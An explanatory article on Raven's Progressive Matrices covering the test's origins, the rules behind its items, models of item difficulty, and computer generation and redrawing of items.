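# Raven's Progressive Matrices: rule induction and the novelty of items

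## The test and how one item is solved

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal test of reasoning. Each item shows a grid of figures, usually three rows by three columns, with the bottom-right cell missing. The solver works out the rules that govern the figures and picks the missing figure from a set of options, eight for a 3 × 3 grid. The matrices are called "progressive" because the items get harder as the test goes on. Psychologists give the test to people from about age five to old age. Schools, clinics and armies have also adopted it because it requires no reading or speech.

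### What Raven and Penrose set out to measure

The test dates from 1936. The English psychologist John C. Raven was then assisting Lionel Penrose, a geneticist studying how heredity and environment contribute to what people at the time called mental deficiency. Raven gave the Stanford–Binet, a widely used intelligence scale, to the parents and siblings of children whom the schools had classed as deficient. The scale was awkward to administer in homes, schools and workplaces, often amid noise and with relatives trying to help. Its total score also mixed so many abilities that he could not tell what a score meant. He wanted a test that was quick to explain, easy to score and based on a theory.

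The theory came from Charles Spearman, a psychologist at University College London whom Raven had got to know as a student. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) described two mental operations that reasoning tests require. To educe, or draw out, a relation is to see how one thing relates to another. To educe a correlate is to apply that relation to a third thing to get a fourth. One of his examples is the analogy "Here is to There as Now is to … ?" The solver works out how Here relates to There, then applies the same relation to Now to get Then. A matrix item requires both operations but uses figures instead of words. The complete rows supply the relations, and the missing cell is the correlate. Raven paired the matrices with a vocabulary test, which was meant to measure the complementary ability to store and reproduce what one has learned.

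Neither Spearman's terms nor Raven's plans specified the mental steps needed to solve a particular item. For *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Carpenter, Just and Shell, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, had access to Raven's private notes through his son. Raven had built his items around six kinds of problem, which he ranked by difficulty using intuition and clinical experience. He defined them mostly by features of the figures and hardly at all by the solver's mental processes. Later editors selected and ordered items by how often people failed them, so the test in use reflects partly Raven's unwritten theory of reasoning and partly these failure rates. Carpenter and her co-authors had to reconstruct the mental steps themselves.

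The test has three main forms. The Standard Progressive Matrices, first published in 1938, has 60 items in five sets of 12. The Coloured Progressive Matrices is for children of about five to eleven, older people and people with disabilities. It consists of the first two Standard sets with another set of 12 between them, and most of its items have coloured backgrounds. The Advanced Progressive Matrices is for adolescents and adults of above-average ability. Set I has 12 items, often used as practice, and Set II has 36. Parallel versions of the Standard and Coloured forms appeared in 1998 because the originals had become too well known. The new items matched the old ones in average success rate.

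### One item, step by step

The real items are confidential, so Carpenter and colleagues illustrated the first item of Advanced Set II with a substitute that has the same rules but different figures. Each cell holds a geometric shape with lines through it, and three things vary from cell to cell.

| Attribute | Rule | What the missing cell needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Each row has a diamond, a triangle and a square | The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so a square |
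| Line texture | Each row has dark, striped and clear lines | The bottom row still lacks dark lines |
| Line orientation | The same within a row: vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle, oblique at the bottom | Oblique, from upper left to lower right |

Of the eight options, only number 5 is a square with a dark oblique line. Some of the others can attract people who stop before finding all the rules. Someone who has found only the rule for shape knows that the answer contains a square, and might choose option 2 or 8. Someone who has found only the rule for texture might choose option 3, which has the dark line but is wrong in another respect.

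A wrong choice can therefore suggest how a person went wrong. *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* (Kunda, Soulières and colleagues, 2016) sorts wrong options into four types by the mistake that would lead a person to choose them. An "incomplete correlate" is nearly right. It may differ from the answer in a single attribute or lack one element, and a person who picks it has more or less understood the item. The other types result from cruder mistakes, such as copying a cell next to the gap, choosing the option that stands out most, or combining cells by the wrong rule.

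Carpenter and colleagues also recorded where students looked and what they said aloud while solving the real item behind this example. One fairly typical student, who got 41% of the items wrong overall, first looked back and forth between the first two cells of the top row, then scanned the whole row several times. The student remarked on one attribute at a time (the researchers translated the remarks to fit the figures in the substitute item). There was a diamond, a square and a triangle; each had lines through it; the shadings differed; the lines went from vertical to horizontal to oblique. The student looked at 44 places in the grid before looking at any answer option, then glanced at two options, went over the grid again and concluded that the answer should be a square. The student then looked at option 5 for almost two seconds and made the remark about the black line. All this took a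 little over 20 seconds. The student mostly named attributes without stating the rule, so a spoken record like this shows the order of a person's discoveries better than their exact content.

The solver must first identify the elements in each cell, which in this example are a shape and its lines, and the attributes on which they vary. The solver must then match the elements across cells, to compare lines with lines and shapes with shapes. Carpenter and colleagues call this step correspondence finding. It is nearly automatic in this example, but some items have several similar figures in a cell, and it may be unclear which figure matches which in the next cell.

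The next step is rule induction, which means working out the general rule from the visible cells. The solver has to compare the top row with the lower rows to tell whether the order of the three shapes matters or only that each appears once. The sample item has two of the five types of rule that Carpenter and colleagues identified in the test. Finally, the solver has to combine the results into one figure, which means remembering "square" while still working on the lines. Keeping track of what one has found and what remains unexplained is called goal management, and it matters more when an item has more rules.

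### Difficulty, correlation and the general factor

Psychologists commonly measure an item's difficulty by its error rate, the share of people who get it wrong. The item behind the example is easy, and only 8% of the students in one of Carpenter and colleagues' experiments and 9% in another failed it. The error rate on the last item of Set II was 83%. In 1964 the psychologist A. R. Forbes published error rates for 2,256 British adults, including applicants for telephone engineering jobs, trainee teachers and air force recruits. The rates rose with almost every item from the first of Set II to the last. Some of the rise at the end is due to the time limit, because people who ran out of time before the final items count as having failed them.

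An item's error rate depends on both the item and the group of people taking it. Carpenter and colleagues' students made fewer errors than Forbes's adults, but the same items tended to be hard for both groups, with a correlation of 0.91 over 27 items. A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of measurements go together. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises.

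Correlations between tests are also where the idea of general intelligence comes from. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even tests with little visible in common. Spearman proposed that every score reflects a general factor, *g*, which enters into all tests, and a specific factor peculiar to the one test. The proposal has a consequence that anyone can check. If two tests share nothing but *g*, the correlation between them equals the product of their separate correlations with *g*. For any four tests it follows that

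*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃ = 0,

apart from chance error, because both products multiply the same four numbers. Spearman worked this out for tests of following directions (1), memory for digits (2), synonyms (3) and story completion (4). The result was 0.781 × 0.341 − 0.815 × 0.322 = 0.004, well within the probable error of 0.020.

Some groups of tests correlate more strongly with one another than *g* alone allows, so later psychologists had to add further factors. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary critic, showed that tests can all correlate positively without any single ability behind them. It is safest to treat *g* as a summary of how test scores go together and leave the cause open. The matrices have one of the highest correlations with *g* of any single test, around 0.80, though Raven did not want them called an intelligence test.

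Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, later divided general ability into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems with little help from learned knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has already built up, such as vocabulary. Psychologists usually treat the matrices as a measure of fluid intelligence. This interpretation depends on the problems being new to the person, since someone who already knows how such items work is no longer solving a new problem in quite the same sense.

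### The centre of the map, and what a correlation leaves open

In *The complexity continuum in the radex and hierarchical models of intelligence*, Marshalek, Lohman and Snow (1983) used a scaling method that turns correlations between tests into a map, with each test as a point and strongly correlated tests close together. On the map for 241 high school students, Raven's test and other complex reasoning tests lay near the centre. Simpler tests lay further out and clustered by verbal, numerical or spatial content. Content hardly mattered near the centre, where a test of completing letter series lay close to Raven's test. The further a test was from the centre, the more weakly it correlated with *g*. Snow, Kyllonen and Marshalek found very similar maps in other data sets, and in 1984 they drew an idealised version with Raven's test in the middle.

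Marshalek and colleagues suggested as an explanation that complex tasks depend more on the processes by which people assemble, monitor and adapt a plan. This may well be right, but the map can't be used to confirm it, because it is built only from correlations between total scores. The matrices would sit in the same place whether they shared rule-finding, record-keeping or persistence with the tests near them. Total scores also hide differences between people because, as Kunda and colleagues point out, two people can solve the test in entirely different ways and get the same score.

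Working memory is the best-studied case. Its capacity is how much a person can hold in mind while doing something else, and psychologists measure it with span tests. In a digit-span test, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it forwards or backwards. Repeating the digits forwards mostly requires storage, while repeating them backwards also requires rearranging them. Complex span tests add a separate task. *On The (Un)importance of Working Memory in Speech-in-Noise Processing* describes the reading-span test, in which people read sentences and judge whether each is plausible while trying to remember parts of them. In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013) gave 270 people several classes of working-memory task. They found that a single general capacity accounted well for what the tasks had in common,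 and that this capacity was very strongly related to fluid intelligence.

The measured correlation between working memory capacity and intelligence depends on the method. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews one analysis of 86 samples in which the correlation averaged 0.48. Other researchers reanalysed those data to correct methodological flaws, estimated what several tests of each ability had in common, and found a correlation of 0.85. A separate analysis of 14 data sets with estimates of that kind gave 0.72 for fluid intelligence. Some researchers concluded that reasoning is little more than working memory, but the same figures would also appear if good reasoners found better strategies for span tests, or if motivated people tried harder at both kinds of test. In some of the studies, the two kinds of test also overlapped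 in content because both included arithmetic.

Hagemann and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They randomly divided 60 Heidelberg students into four groups. Each student solved 18 items of Advanced Set II while a metronome beat once a second. One group had to call out a random digit on every beat, which occupies the part of working memory that controls attention. Another repeatedly counted from one to four, a third pressed four keys in a circle, and the fourth ignored the beat. Only the random-digit group solved fewer items, and the difference accounted for about 15% of the variance in scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with span tests instead of the matrices, the secondary tasks accounted for 40%. So loading working memory does lower scores on the matrices, which correlations alone could not have established, but by less than one would expect if the matrices were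 simply another span test. The percentages are rough because each group had only about fifteen students. The lower scores also don't show whether the distracted students overlooked an attribute, failed to find a rule, or found it and then forgot it.

Answering that requires examining what the solver has to do at each step of an item, and how much depends on the item being new, in whatever sense of the word. Carpenter and colleagues expected extensive practice or instruction to make managing goals routine and the problems easier. If so, the same grid places different demands on first-time and practised solvers.

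## The rules behind the items and what makes an item hard

Carpenter and colleagues found that five rules account for the variation in almost every item they examined from the Advanced test. An item can combine different rules or use the same rule more than once. If shape and shading each take three values in every row, for instance, the item has two tokens of one type of rule. Items can therefore differ in which rules they use, how many tokens they have, or both, and the two differences are hard to separate.

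### The five rules

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A value stays the same within a row but changes from row to row | All circles in the top row, all squares in the middle, all triangles at the bottom |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | An attribute such as size, position or number goes up or down from each cell to the next | One dot, two dots, three dots |
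| Figure addition or subtraction | The third cell combines the figures in the first two, or shows what is left of one after removing the other | A vertical line, a horizontal line, a cross |
| Distribution of three values | Three values appear once each, in any order | A circle, a square, a triangle |
| Distribution of two values | An element appears in two of the three cells and is missing from the third | A star, a star, no star |

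The test instructions tell people to look across the rows and then down the columns. In most items the same types of rule hold in both directions. Most students in the experiments worked by rows, so the rules are defined by rows too.

Apart from a constant, a progression is the easiest of these rules to find, because comparing two cells is enough to suggest it. Someone who sees one dot and then two dots can guess "one more each time" and use the third cell to check. When a row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, comparing any two cells shows only that the shapes differ. The solver has to consider all three cells together to see that each shape appears once in the row. Addition also requires all three cells, since a vertical line and a horizontal line have no obvious connection until the cross appears. The students who had trouble with these items often kept looking for a single change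 that would lead from each cell to the next.

A constant requires even less, because there is only one value to remember. Six items that combined a constant with other rules had an error rate of 30%, compared with 28% for eight comparable items without one.

Distribution of two values is harder to see because it depends partly on what is absent. Suppose the first cell of a row has a vertical line and a horizontal line, the second has a vertical line and a V, and the third has a horizontal line and a V. Each element appears in two of the three cells. A solver comparing the first two cells will match the vertical lines, which leaves a horizontal line in one cell and a V in the other. The solver then has to treat the horizontal line as missing from the second cell, because matching it with the V, though natural, leads to no rule. Carpenter and colleagues reported that every student correctly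 described each of the other four rules on at least some items. Knowing the rule at all seemed to separate stronger students from weaker ones only for distribution of two values.

### Error rates and the number of rules

The main evidence on difficulty comes from two small experiments. In the first, 12 Carnegie Mellon students thought aloud while solving 34 of the 48 Advanced items, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers left out several items whose patterns were too fine for their screen. Thinking aloud and eye tracking might have changed how people solved the items, so 19 other students took the test without either. The same items were hard for them (a correlation of 0.93), although they made somewhat fewer errors.

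In the second experiment, 22 students worked silently on each item, chose an answer and then described the rules behind it. They did 40 items in two sessions about a week apart. Roughly half the items came from the Standard test, to provide more examples of the harder rules.

The table gives the error rates. The rule counts exclude constants. The number of items in each group for the first experiment is derived from the rules that Carpenter and colleagues published for each item.

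| Rules in the item | Items in first experiment | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One progression | 8 | 6% | 9% |
| One addition or subtraction | 6 | 17% | 13% |
| One distribution of three | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| Two distributions of three | 6 | 29% | 21% |
| Two different rules | 2 | 48% | 54% |
| Three or four distributions of two | 4 | 56% | 42% |
| Distributions of two and of three, four tokens in all | 2 | 59% | 54% |
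| Three distributions of three | 2 | 66% | 77% |

The number of rule tokens alone explained 57% of the variance in error rates across the 32 items that fitted the five rules. This is a lot for a measure that ignores the type of rule. Including constants in the count lowered the figure to 45%, as expected if constants add almost nothing to difficulty. The average error rate was 16% for items with one token and 59% for items with three or four.

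A second distribution of three values added no errors in either experiment, but a third one more than doubled them. Several rows of the table are based on only two items. In the first experiment, 42% of the students got one of the two items with a single distribution of three wrong, compared with only 14% in the second. The first experiment had 12 students, so each student accounts for about 8 percentage points and the 29% for this rule is a rough figure.

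Distribution of two values never occurs in these items with fewer than three tokens, so its high error rate could be due to the rule, the number of tokens or both. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Many of the items with several rules also contain misleading cues about which elements belong together, which are a separate source of errors. The token count is a good predictor partly because several kinds of difficulty tend to increase with it.

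### Items that fit two rules, or none

Some items can be described by more than one set of rules. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, which can be called a distribution of three directions or a progression in which the arrow turns 120 degrees each time. Distribution of two values can also be described as a rule that the third cell keeps whatever appears in exactly one of the first two cells and drops whatever appears in both. In the example with the lines and the V, the vertical line drops out and the other two elements remain.

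In both cases the two rules lead to the same missing figure, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer key. It does affect measurements of how hard each rule is, because a student who sees the arrow turning has solved a progression, while one who lists three directions has used the other rule. The researchers settled such cases by choosing the rule that the highest-scoring students mentioned most often. These 12 students fully described a classifiable rule in only 51% of cases, but they seldom contradicted one another when they did.

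Two items, numbers 18 and 19 of Set II, fitted none of the five rules. They were not especially hard; of the 12 students in the first experiment, 42% failed one and 33% failed the other, so most worked out a regularity that the taxonomy lacks. Students also applied the existing rules flexibly. In one item, some figures had to be added in one row and subtracted in another, and students still described this as addition or subtraction. The five rules are best taken as a good summary of the items Raven drew rather than a limit on what people can induce.

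A survey cited by Carpenter and colleagues gives the list of Raven rules some outside support. Jacobs and Vandeventer examined figure analogies from 166 intelligence tests and found that 12 relations covered many of them. Several of these relations closely match rules in the list, including unique addition, which corresponds to distribution of two values.

It is less clear that the five rules represent five different kinds of difficulty. In *What do Raven's Matrices measure?* (2005), the psychologists Mackintosh and Bennett compared men's and women's results by type of rule. Men did better on items with addition or subtraction and distribution of two values, but not on items with progression and distribution of three. If all the rules drew equally on one ability, a gap on some should come with a gap on the others. The rules that showed no gap require the solver to track how an attribute changes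 from cell to cell, whereas those that showed one require tracking which elements are present and which are missing. A sex difference can't show which ability is behind the split, but it suggests that a total score combines at least two somewhat different things.

### Why the correct answer assumes a simple rule

A more basic problem affects every item, including those that fit the taxonomy perfectly. A finite number of cells never determines a single rule. Take a grid where the number of dots in row *r* and column *c* is *r* + *c* − 1. The top row has 1, 2 and 3 dots, the middle row 2, 3 and 4, and the bottom row 3, 4 and a gap. Almost anyone would put 5 dots in the gap. But consider the formula

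*n* = *r* + *c* − 1 + *k*(*r* − 1)(*r* − 2)(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2).

The extra term is zero in all eight visible cells, whatever the value of *k*, because at least one of the brackets is zero unless *r* and *c* are both 3. In the missing cell the term equals 4*k*, so the answer is 5 + 4*k* dots, which is nine if *k* = 1 and one if *k* = −1.

The grid doesn't rule out this formula, but people reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and the answer key depends on their doing so. Carpenter and colleagues rely on the same preference for simplicity when they look for rules that are "economical" as well as complete. This usually causes no trouble because people agree on which rule is simplest and the options don't include answers that stranger rules would produce. Still, a person who finds a different rule more natural can get an item wrong without making a logical mistake.

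Test designers can reduce the ambiguity by telling people in advance which rules to expect. Preuß and Preckel (2025) analysed a test of this kind in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*. Everyone received a booklet of practice items explaining all the rules and was advised to begin only after understanding them. The test's makers also screened the items for alternative routes to a solution. These steps make the correct answer much easier to defend, but knowing the rules changes the task, because people can recognise the ones in an item and no longer have to induce them from scratch.

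### Predicting difficulty from a list of rules

If rules make items hard, it should be possible to calculate an item's difficulty from the rules in it. Psychologists do this with the linear logistic test model. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) use a version with added terms for practice in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*. Without those terms, the model is

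ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − Σ *w*·α.

*P* is the probability that a given person solves a given item, so *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds of success, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of those odds. On the right, θ is the person's ability. Each type of rule has a difficulty α, and *w* is the number of times the item uses that type. The researcher takes *w* from the design of the items, then estimates abilities and rule difficulties from people's answers.

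Suppose a person has an ability of 1, a progression has a difficulty of 0.4, and a distribution of three values has a difficulty of 0.9 (these values are invented). For an item with one distribution, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and *P* is about 0.52. For an item with one progression and two distributions, it is 1 − (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) = −1.2, and *P* is about 0.23.

Each additional token lowers the log odds by a fixed amount, but the drop in probability varies. Adding a second distribution to the first item would lower this person's chances from 0.52 to 0.31. Adding the progression as well would lower them by only another 0.08.

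One might instead expect the chances of handling each part to multiply, because a person who misses one rule can't work out the complete answer, however well they handle the others. With the same invented numbers, the person solves an item with only a progression rule with probability 0.65 and an item with only a distribution rule with probability 0.52, so the chance of solving the three-rule item would be 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.18.

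Preuß and Preckel read the theory of Carpenter and her co-authors as implying such a product, and tested it against the additive model. They recruited 633 people aged 13 to 58 through schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted. The test had 26 unusually hard 4 × 4 items and no time limit, and every item included an option saying that none of the others was correct. For the 18 items that met the statistical requirements, the additive model explained 83% of the variance in difficulty and the product model 49%. Dropping the two items that the product model fitted worst improved both models, but the additive model still fitted better.

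The 83% probably overstates how well the additive model explains item difficulty. The model used nine components, five for rules and four for how the designers arranged and drew the figures, to explain the difficulty of only 18 items. Nine random predictors in an ordinary regression would explain about half the variance in 18 items on average. The researchers' estimates held up well in a separate online sample, but those people solved the same items. By comparison, the 57% that Carpenter's team obtained from a single count over 32 items is quite impressive.

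The comparison between the two models is fairer because both used the same components, but it doesn't show that people can solve an item without some of its rules. When success is rare, 1 − *P* is close to 1, so the log odds are close to the logarithm of *P*. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so for very hard items the additive model behaves much like the product. In the invented example the two give 0.23 and 0.18. The people in this study had also learned the rules beforehand, which would have reduced the risk of missing one. The result is good evidence that adding up the difficulties of the components predicts how hard an item is, but weaker evidence about how people solve it.

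### A test built from the taxonomy

Raven's items are poorly suited to such models because he did not design them around these rules. For her Abstract Reasoning Test, described in 1998, the psychologist Susan Embretson started from the kinds of item structure that Carpenter's team had identified and drew new figures to fit them. Each item has a specification that sets the type and number of rules.

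Lozano and colleagues reanalysed Embretson's data from 818 military recruits, keeping 765 after removing those with implausibly fast responses. Each recruit took one of three 34-item forms of the test, which shared the same recipes but used different objects. Rules and figural properties together explained 70% of the variance in item difficulty, and an item's position in the test did not add significantly to this. Scores on the test correlated 0.78 with scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Embretson's test thus measured much of what Raven's does without using any of his drawings, which is perhaps the best argument that the taxonomy captured something important about the items.

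The figural properties concern how an item is drawn. Embretson distinguished three:

- Overlay means that objects lie on top of one another, such as a star over a square.
- Fusion means that several objects can look like one larger object, as when two half-circles meet and form a circle.
- Distortion means that corresponding objects change shape, so that a square in one cell might be stretched or bent in the next.

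None of these alters the rules, but all of them could make it harder to see what the rules apply to. Among Raven's Advanced items, Embretson found that those with distortion tended to be harder and those with overlay or fusion tended to be easier, although the effect of overlay was only marginally significant. In Preuß and Preckel's additive model, by contrast, overlap and fusion, treated as one component, contributed more to difficulty than any rule did.

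The conflict may come from the choice of items. Raven did not vary the drawing independently of the rules, so fused figures may have ended up in items with easier rules. The items that Preuß and Preckel analysed did not combine every rule with every way of drawing either, and only very able people took them. It seems safe to conclude that the drawing affects difficulty and that the rules alone do not fully explain it, but how much each property adds remains uncertain.

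Embretson's test also inherited a weakness from Raven's. Only three of its 34 items use distribution of two values. One combines it with an addition or subtraction, and the other two, near the end, each use it three times. No item uses the rule only once and by itself, so the test is little better than Raven's at showing whether the rule is hard on its own. Lozano and colleagues caution that rules might interact in ways an additive model leaves out, and none of the models they tried reproduced the recruits' pattern of answers well.

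### Generating items by computer

A computer can produce an item once it has been written as a set of instructions. This is useful because the test depends on people not having seen the items before, and writing new ones by hand takes a long time. Designers of such programs distinguish between radicals, the features meant to determine difficulty, and incidentals, the surface features meant to have no effect on it. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes a program called MatrixDeveloper that uses this distinction. The test designer chooses which of six rules an item will use, and the program randomly picks the shapes, their number and whether they are black or white. Embretson's figural properties are a reason to check that the incidentals don't affect difficulty, since randomly chosen shapes could happen to fuse.

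*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent generator, a free package for the statistical language R. The user chooses a figure for the first cell and the rules to apply across the rows and down the columns. The package copies the figure into every cell and then transforms the copies. For example, it can make a progression by growing or shrinking a square by a fixed proportion along the row. It can also shuffle a circle, a square and a triangle along each row to make a distribution of three values.

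For rules that combine figures, the package divides the figures into three sets, A, B and C. The first cell of a row shows A and C and the second shows A and B. The third cell depends on the rule:

| Rule in matRiks | Third cell | Nearest rule in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OR | A, B and C | Figure addition |
| XOR ("exclusive or") | B and C | Distribution of two values |
| AND | A only | None |

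Under XOR, whatever the first two cells share disappears from the third, and every set appears in exactly two of the three cells. The package uses this alternative description to produce a distribution of two values.

Epifania and colleagues also list 17 rules that earlier research has used to build matrices. The list is longer than Carpenter's mainly because it classifies rules differently. "Changes in size" and "changes in filling", for instance, name attributes, and either attribute could follow a progression or a distribution. The package bases its wrong options on the four types of error that Kunda and her co-authors described. It doesn't calculate an item's difficulty. Epifania and colleagues expect logical rules such as XOR to be harder than changes in shape or size, but say that nobody can give precise figures for individual rules in advance, so test designers still have to try the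 items on people.

Some of the same researchers did this with children. In *Multi-method validation of the new computerized test of fluid intelligence MatriKS*, de Chiusole, Epifania and colleagues (2026) report results from 568 Italians aged 4 to 11. They left out logical rules such as AND because, in Jean Piaget's theory of development, logical thinking of this kind typically emerges after the age of 12. The test therefore can't show whether younger children could have managed these rules. One of their statistical models assumes that, apart from lucky guesses and careless errors, a child solves an item only if they have all the skills it requires. This is close to the product idea that did poorly in the study of gifted test-takers, but de Chiusole and colleagues found that the model fit the children's answers acceptably. Researchers have not settled how the difficulties of separate rules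 combine.

Other generators make items for testing AI systems. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) uses constants, progressions with steps of one or two, arithmetic and distributions of three values, and it can make the rows longer than three cells. The *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) varies shape, colour, size, rotation and number. In its easier items, the value of an attribute depends only on the column, so it can be copied from the cell above the gap. In the harder items, the value depends on (row + column) mod 3, the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. The remainders are 2, 0, 1 in the top row, 0, 1, 2 in the middle and 1, 2, 0 at the bottom. Each value appears once in every row and column, so this is also a distribution of three values. Neither set of rules includes distribution of two values, the one rule that some of the students in Carpenter's experiments did not seem to know.

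## Identifying objects and attributes and matching them across cells

A list of rules leaves out how the solver works out what the rules apply to. Once the solver has decided that the shapes form one series and the lines through them another, it is easy to check that each shape appears once in a row. But a cell shows only a pattern of marks, and the solver may group the marks wrongly or match them wrongly across cells.

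Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a cell containing a shaded square, followed by a cell containing a shaded triangle and an unshaded square. The solver could match the two squares, in which case the shading has changed, or the two shaded figures, in which case the shape has changed. These two cells don't show which match is correct, so the solver has to try one and see whether it leads to a rule that holds across the row. Finding correspondences and inducing rules therefore depend on each other, because the solver needs a tentative match to look for a rule, and only a rule can confirm the match.

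### When figures with the same name do not belong together

*What One Intelligence Test Measures* adapts its main example from item 28 of Advanced Set II. The cells contain rectangles, curves and straight lines, some horizontal and some vertical. The grid below is a new arrangement that follows the same rules.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 1 horizontal rectangle, 1 vertical curve | 2 horizontal curves, 3 vertical lines | 3 horizontal lines, 2 vertical rectangles |
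| **Middle row** | 3 horizontal curves, 2 vertical lines | 1 horizontal line, 1 vertical rectangle | 2 horizontal rectangles, 3 vertical curves |
| **Bottom row** | 2 horizontal lines, 3 vertical rectangles | 3 horizontal rectangles, 2 vertical curves | ? |

Grouping figures with the same name, the natural first step, doesn't produce a workable rule. The cells in the top row contain one, zero and two rectangles. Those in the middle row contain zero, one and two, and the first two cells of the bottom row contain three each. Each kind of figure appears in exactly two cells of every complete row, which suggests that the missing cell needs curves and lines, but this pattern doesn't show how many of each. Grouping the figures by number doesn't work either.

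Grouping the figures by orientation works. The horizontal figures in the top row are one rectangle, two curves and three lines, and those in the middle row are three curves, one line and two rectangles. Each kind of figure and each number appears once per row. The bottom row already has two horizontal lines and three horizontal rectangles, so it needs one horizontal curve. The vertical figures follow the same two rules, and the bottom row needs one vertical line. The item thus uses the distribution of three values rule four times. Every student in Carpenter's experiments could describe that rule, but the item is hard because solvers have to abandon a grouping that seemed obvious.

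The students in the eye-tracking experiment did not see item 28, but they worked on other items with ambiguous or misleading cues about which elements belonged together. For 74% of the errors on those items, their comments showed that they had matched the wrong elements or could not work out which ones matched. Some said they couldn't see a pattern, even after a long search or after trying and dropping several groupings. The 74% figure comes from only 12 students, and mismatching may not have been the original cause of every error. The items with misleading cues mostly had several rule tokens, and a student who lost track of the rules might then have matched the wrong elements.

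Carpenter and colleagues thought that matching figures across cells caused real trouble, but that seeing the figures hardly distinguished good solvers from poor ones. Students seemed to have no difficulty perceiving squares, lines and angles, and scores on the test correlate highly with scores on verbal and numerical tests that involve little visual analysis. When they wrote computer programs to simulate the students, Carpenter and colleagues therefore described the figures to the programs by hand. They based the descriptions on what other people said when asked to describe one cell at a time, with no problem to solve.

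These reasons are good evidence that college students can name the figures in a cell, but weaker evidence that how the figures are drawn makes no difference. A person might name an element when asked and still overlook it among others while searching for a rule. A more direct test is to change how the figures are drawn and keep the same rules.

### Redrawing the figures and keeping the rules

In *Element salience as a predictor of item difficulty for Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Meo, Roberts and Marucci (2007) tested whether an item's difficulty depends on how easily a person can pick out its elements, which they called salience. They compared Raven's items, which have many overlapping or unfamiliar elements, with versions that had the same rules but different figures, including letters. Some versions had elements that were hard to identify but did not overlap, some had elements that overlapped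 but were easy to identify, and some had elements that were easy to identify and did not overlap.

People did worst on the original items. They did significantly better when only one of the two obstacles was present, and best when neither was. The rules were the same throughout, so their number and type can't explain these differences. The result also bears on the conflict between Embretson's findings and Preuß and Preckel's about overlapping figures, because overlap made items harder when the rules were held constant.

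Meo and colleagues suggested that elements that are hard to pick out can add to the load on working memory, but that skill at picking them out need not be related to working memory capacity. If they are right, a person with good working memory and a good grasp of the rules could still lose marks on Raven's items because they have trouble picking out the elements.

Familiar content can also help. *A comparison between element salience versus context as item difficulty factors* tested matrices redrawn either as abstract figures that were easy to tell apart or as realistic things in familiar settings. People did best on realistic items in colour. They did as well on abstract items in colour as on realistic items in black and white, so in this comparison colour made up for the lack of a familiar setting. Colour may help by marking which elements belong together, but it could also just make the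 items more engaging.

De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, measured how complex Raven's own drawings are. They calculated each cell's edge density, the share of its pixels that lie on an edge. They also recruited 599 people online, showed each of them 150 pairs of cells, and asked which cell in each pair was more complex. In the same study, 159 engineering students at Delft worked on 12 items from Advanced Set II, with seven minutes for the whole set, while the researchers tracked their eyes. The students got 7.3 items right on average.

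Edge density and perceived complexity correlated 0.72 but sometimes differed sharply. One cell full of lines ranked 88th out of 96 for edge density but 33rd for perceived complexity, probably because people saw the lines as a single texture. Another cell with a few curved lines ranked 36th for edge density and 84th for perceived complexity. People evidently judge complexity partly by how many separate things they see, which depends on how they group the marks.

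Items with more complex cells took longer and drew more fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot). Both measures of complexity predicted an item's average response time to a statistically significant degree. With only 12 items, a correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to reach significance, so the relationship was fairly strong. Complexity had a more moderate relationship with the percentage of correct answers. Within an item, the students looked more often at complex cells and at the central cell.

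Unlike the redrawing experiment, this study can't separate the effect of the drawing from that of the rules. An item with more rules usually needs more figures, and more figures mean more edges, so visual complexity may partly reflect the number of rules. De Winter and colleagues also report that in the experiment by Meo's team, people answered easy items faster in Raven's original form than with letters. If so, replacing the figures may help only where they are hard to tell apart, and may slow people down where they are already clear.

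### Splitting the item for the solver

Redrawing the elements makes them easier to see, but the solver must still divide the item into parts, which psychologists call segmentation. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of a layout that segments the item for the solver.

The problems used 2 × 2 grids. Each cell contained a small circle with three geometric shapes attached, and each shape was one feature of the problem. The grid worked as an analogy, so whatever happened to a shape between the two cells of the top row had to happen to the corresponding shape in the bottom row. For example, if a circle stayed a circle along the top, a square in the corresponding position below had to stay a square.

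People drew the missing figure in a box that already contained the small circle, rather than choosing it from a set of options. They could work out one shape, draw it, forget it and go on to the next, whereas choosing among options requires people to remember and combine the parts they have already worked out before deciding. One of the experiments also had no time limit, so slow thinkers were at no disadvantage. The researchers thought the only remaining difficulty was concentrating on one shape at a time.

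The problems came in two layouts. The combined layout showed all three shapes together in one grid. The separated layout showed each shape in its own small grid, and the person drew all three parts of the answer in a single box. Both layouts required the same kind of answer.

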